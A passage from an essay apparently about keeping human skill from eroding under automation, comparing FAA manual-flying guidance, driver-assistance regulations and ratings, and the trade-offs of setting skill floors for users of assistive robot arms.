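Aviation comes closest to a skill floor. *Flightpath Management* (2022), guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, advises airlines to let pilots fly by hand, at least sometimes for a whole departure or arrival. The FAA lists the guidance as active, but it isn't binding. Other rules do require airlines to train pilots in certain hand-flown manoeuvres, including flying without reliable airspeed readings, which almost all the pilots in Casner and colleagues' study handled badly.

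The FAA discourages quotas such as ten hours of manual flying a month unless scientific evidence supports them. Nobody has estimated the equivalents of f and g for pilots well enough to provide that evidence. The FAA prefers regular tests of manual flying, but warns that pilots know many of the standard exercises so well that the exercises "may not measure the true underlying skill level". It suggests including surprises, such as flying the last 20 miles to the runway by hand without the usual aids. A test for users of a robot arm would have the same weakness if the bottles were always in the same places.

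Drivers face no such tests, because the rules for driver assistance apply to the car. UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible. It requires them to monitor whether the driver is engaged and to warn a driver who isn't. Because it is a standard for approving vehicles, it can't set how well their owners must still drive unaided. According to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), the UN adopted rules for fully autonomous vehicles in June 2026, and they take effect in January 2027. These vehicles don't rely on an attentive driver.

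Safety ratings put pressure on carmakers, although they aren't legally binding. Euro NCAP, which rates cars sold in Europe, gives credit for driver monitoring. In the United States, IIHS rates the safeguards in partial automation. To check whether the driver can share the steering, a tester gently steers the car from one side of the lane to the other and sees whether the system keeps helping. Two systems stopped helping. Tesla's stayed off until the driver turned it on again, while General Motors' could resume by itself once the car was back in the centre of the lane and the driver had stopped steering.

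A test like this shows how a car responds on one day to someone following a script, but the Tesla drivers in the month-long study needed weeks to learn how little they had to do to satisfy their car's reminders. Raters could detect this kind of learning by asking carmakers for the number of reminders per 1,000 miles in an owner's first and fourth weeks. None of these rules or ratings limits the loss of driving skill, and neither does the AI Act's ban on manipulation.

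### Objections to setting limits

Choosing a reference user means deciding which changes are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that people's tastes change anyway, and that a system that tried to keep them fixed would be undesirable. The choice is even harder for skill. Suppose a person with a progressive illness had a skill of 0.80 when they got a robot arm and has 0.65 a year later. That is 0.15 below their starting skill, 0.05 above the 0.60 they would have fallen to from the illness alone, and 0.05 below the 0.70 they would have kept with daily practice. Measurement can't settle which comparison matters, so designers should at least state which one they use, and preferably let the user choose it.

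Unassisted tests can also be dangerous. Switching off a car's steering assistance on a motorway could cause a crash, and a wheelchair user could fall. The FAA tells airlines to identify the manoeuvres that pilots should practise only in a simulator, and tests at home could similarly use a virtual arm or a soft object. Researchers might instead estimate skill while assistance is on, by calculating where the user's commands alone would have taken the arm. That would be safe, but it assumes that people steer the same way with and without help. It would therefore underestimate the skill of a user who sensibly leaves the fine movements to the machine but can still make them.

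The most serious objection is that a floor could deny help to the people who need it most. In the model, someone with g = 0.1 settles at a skill of 0.67 without help, so a floor of 0.7 would rule out all assistance and still not be met. Designers could easily set the floor too high, because they mostly develop their systems with people who need less help. *SARI*, for example, reports two studies of its arm with non-disabled participants and one pilot study with a single disabled user. Values of f and g from the larger studies might be quite wrong for the people who would own the arm.

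A floor does less harm if it governs practice instead of everyday help. A robotic arm could give full assistance at dinner and, at another time, offer ten minutes of unassisted practice on the movements the user wants to keep. Users should be free to decline, since practice takes effort that some would rather use for something else.
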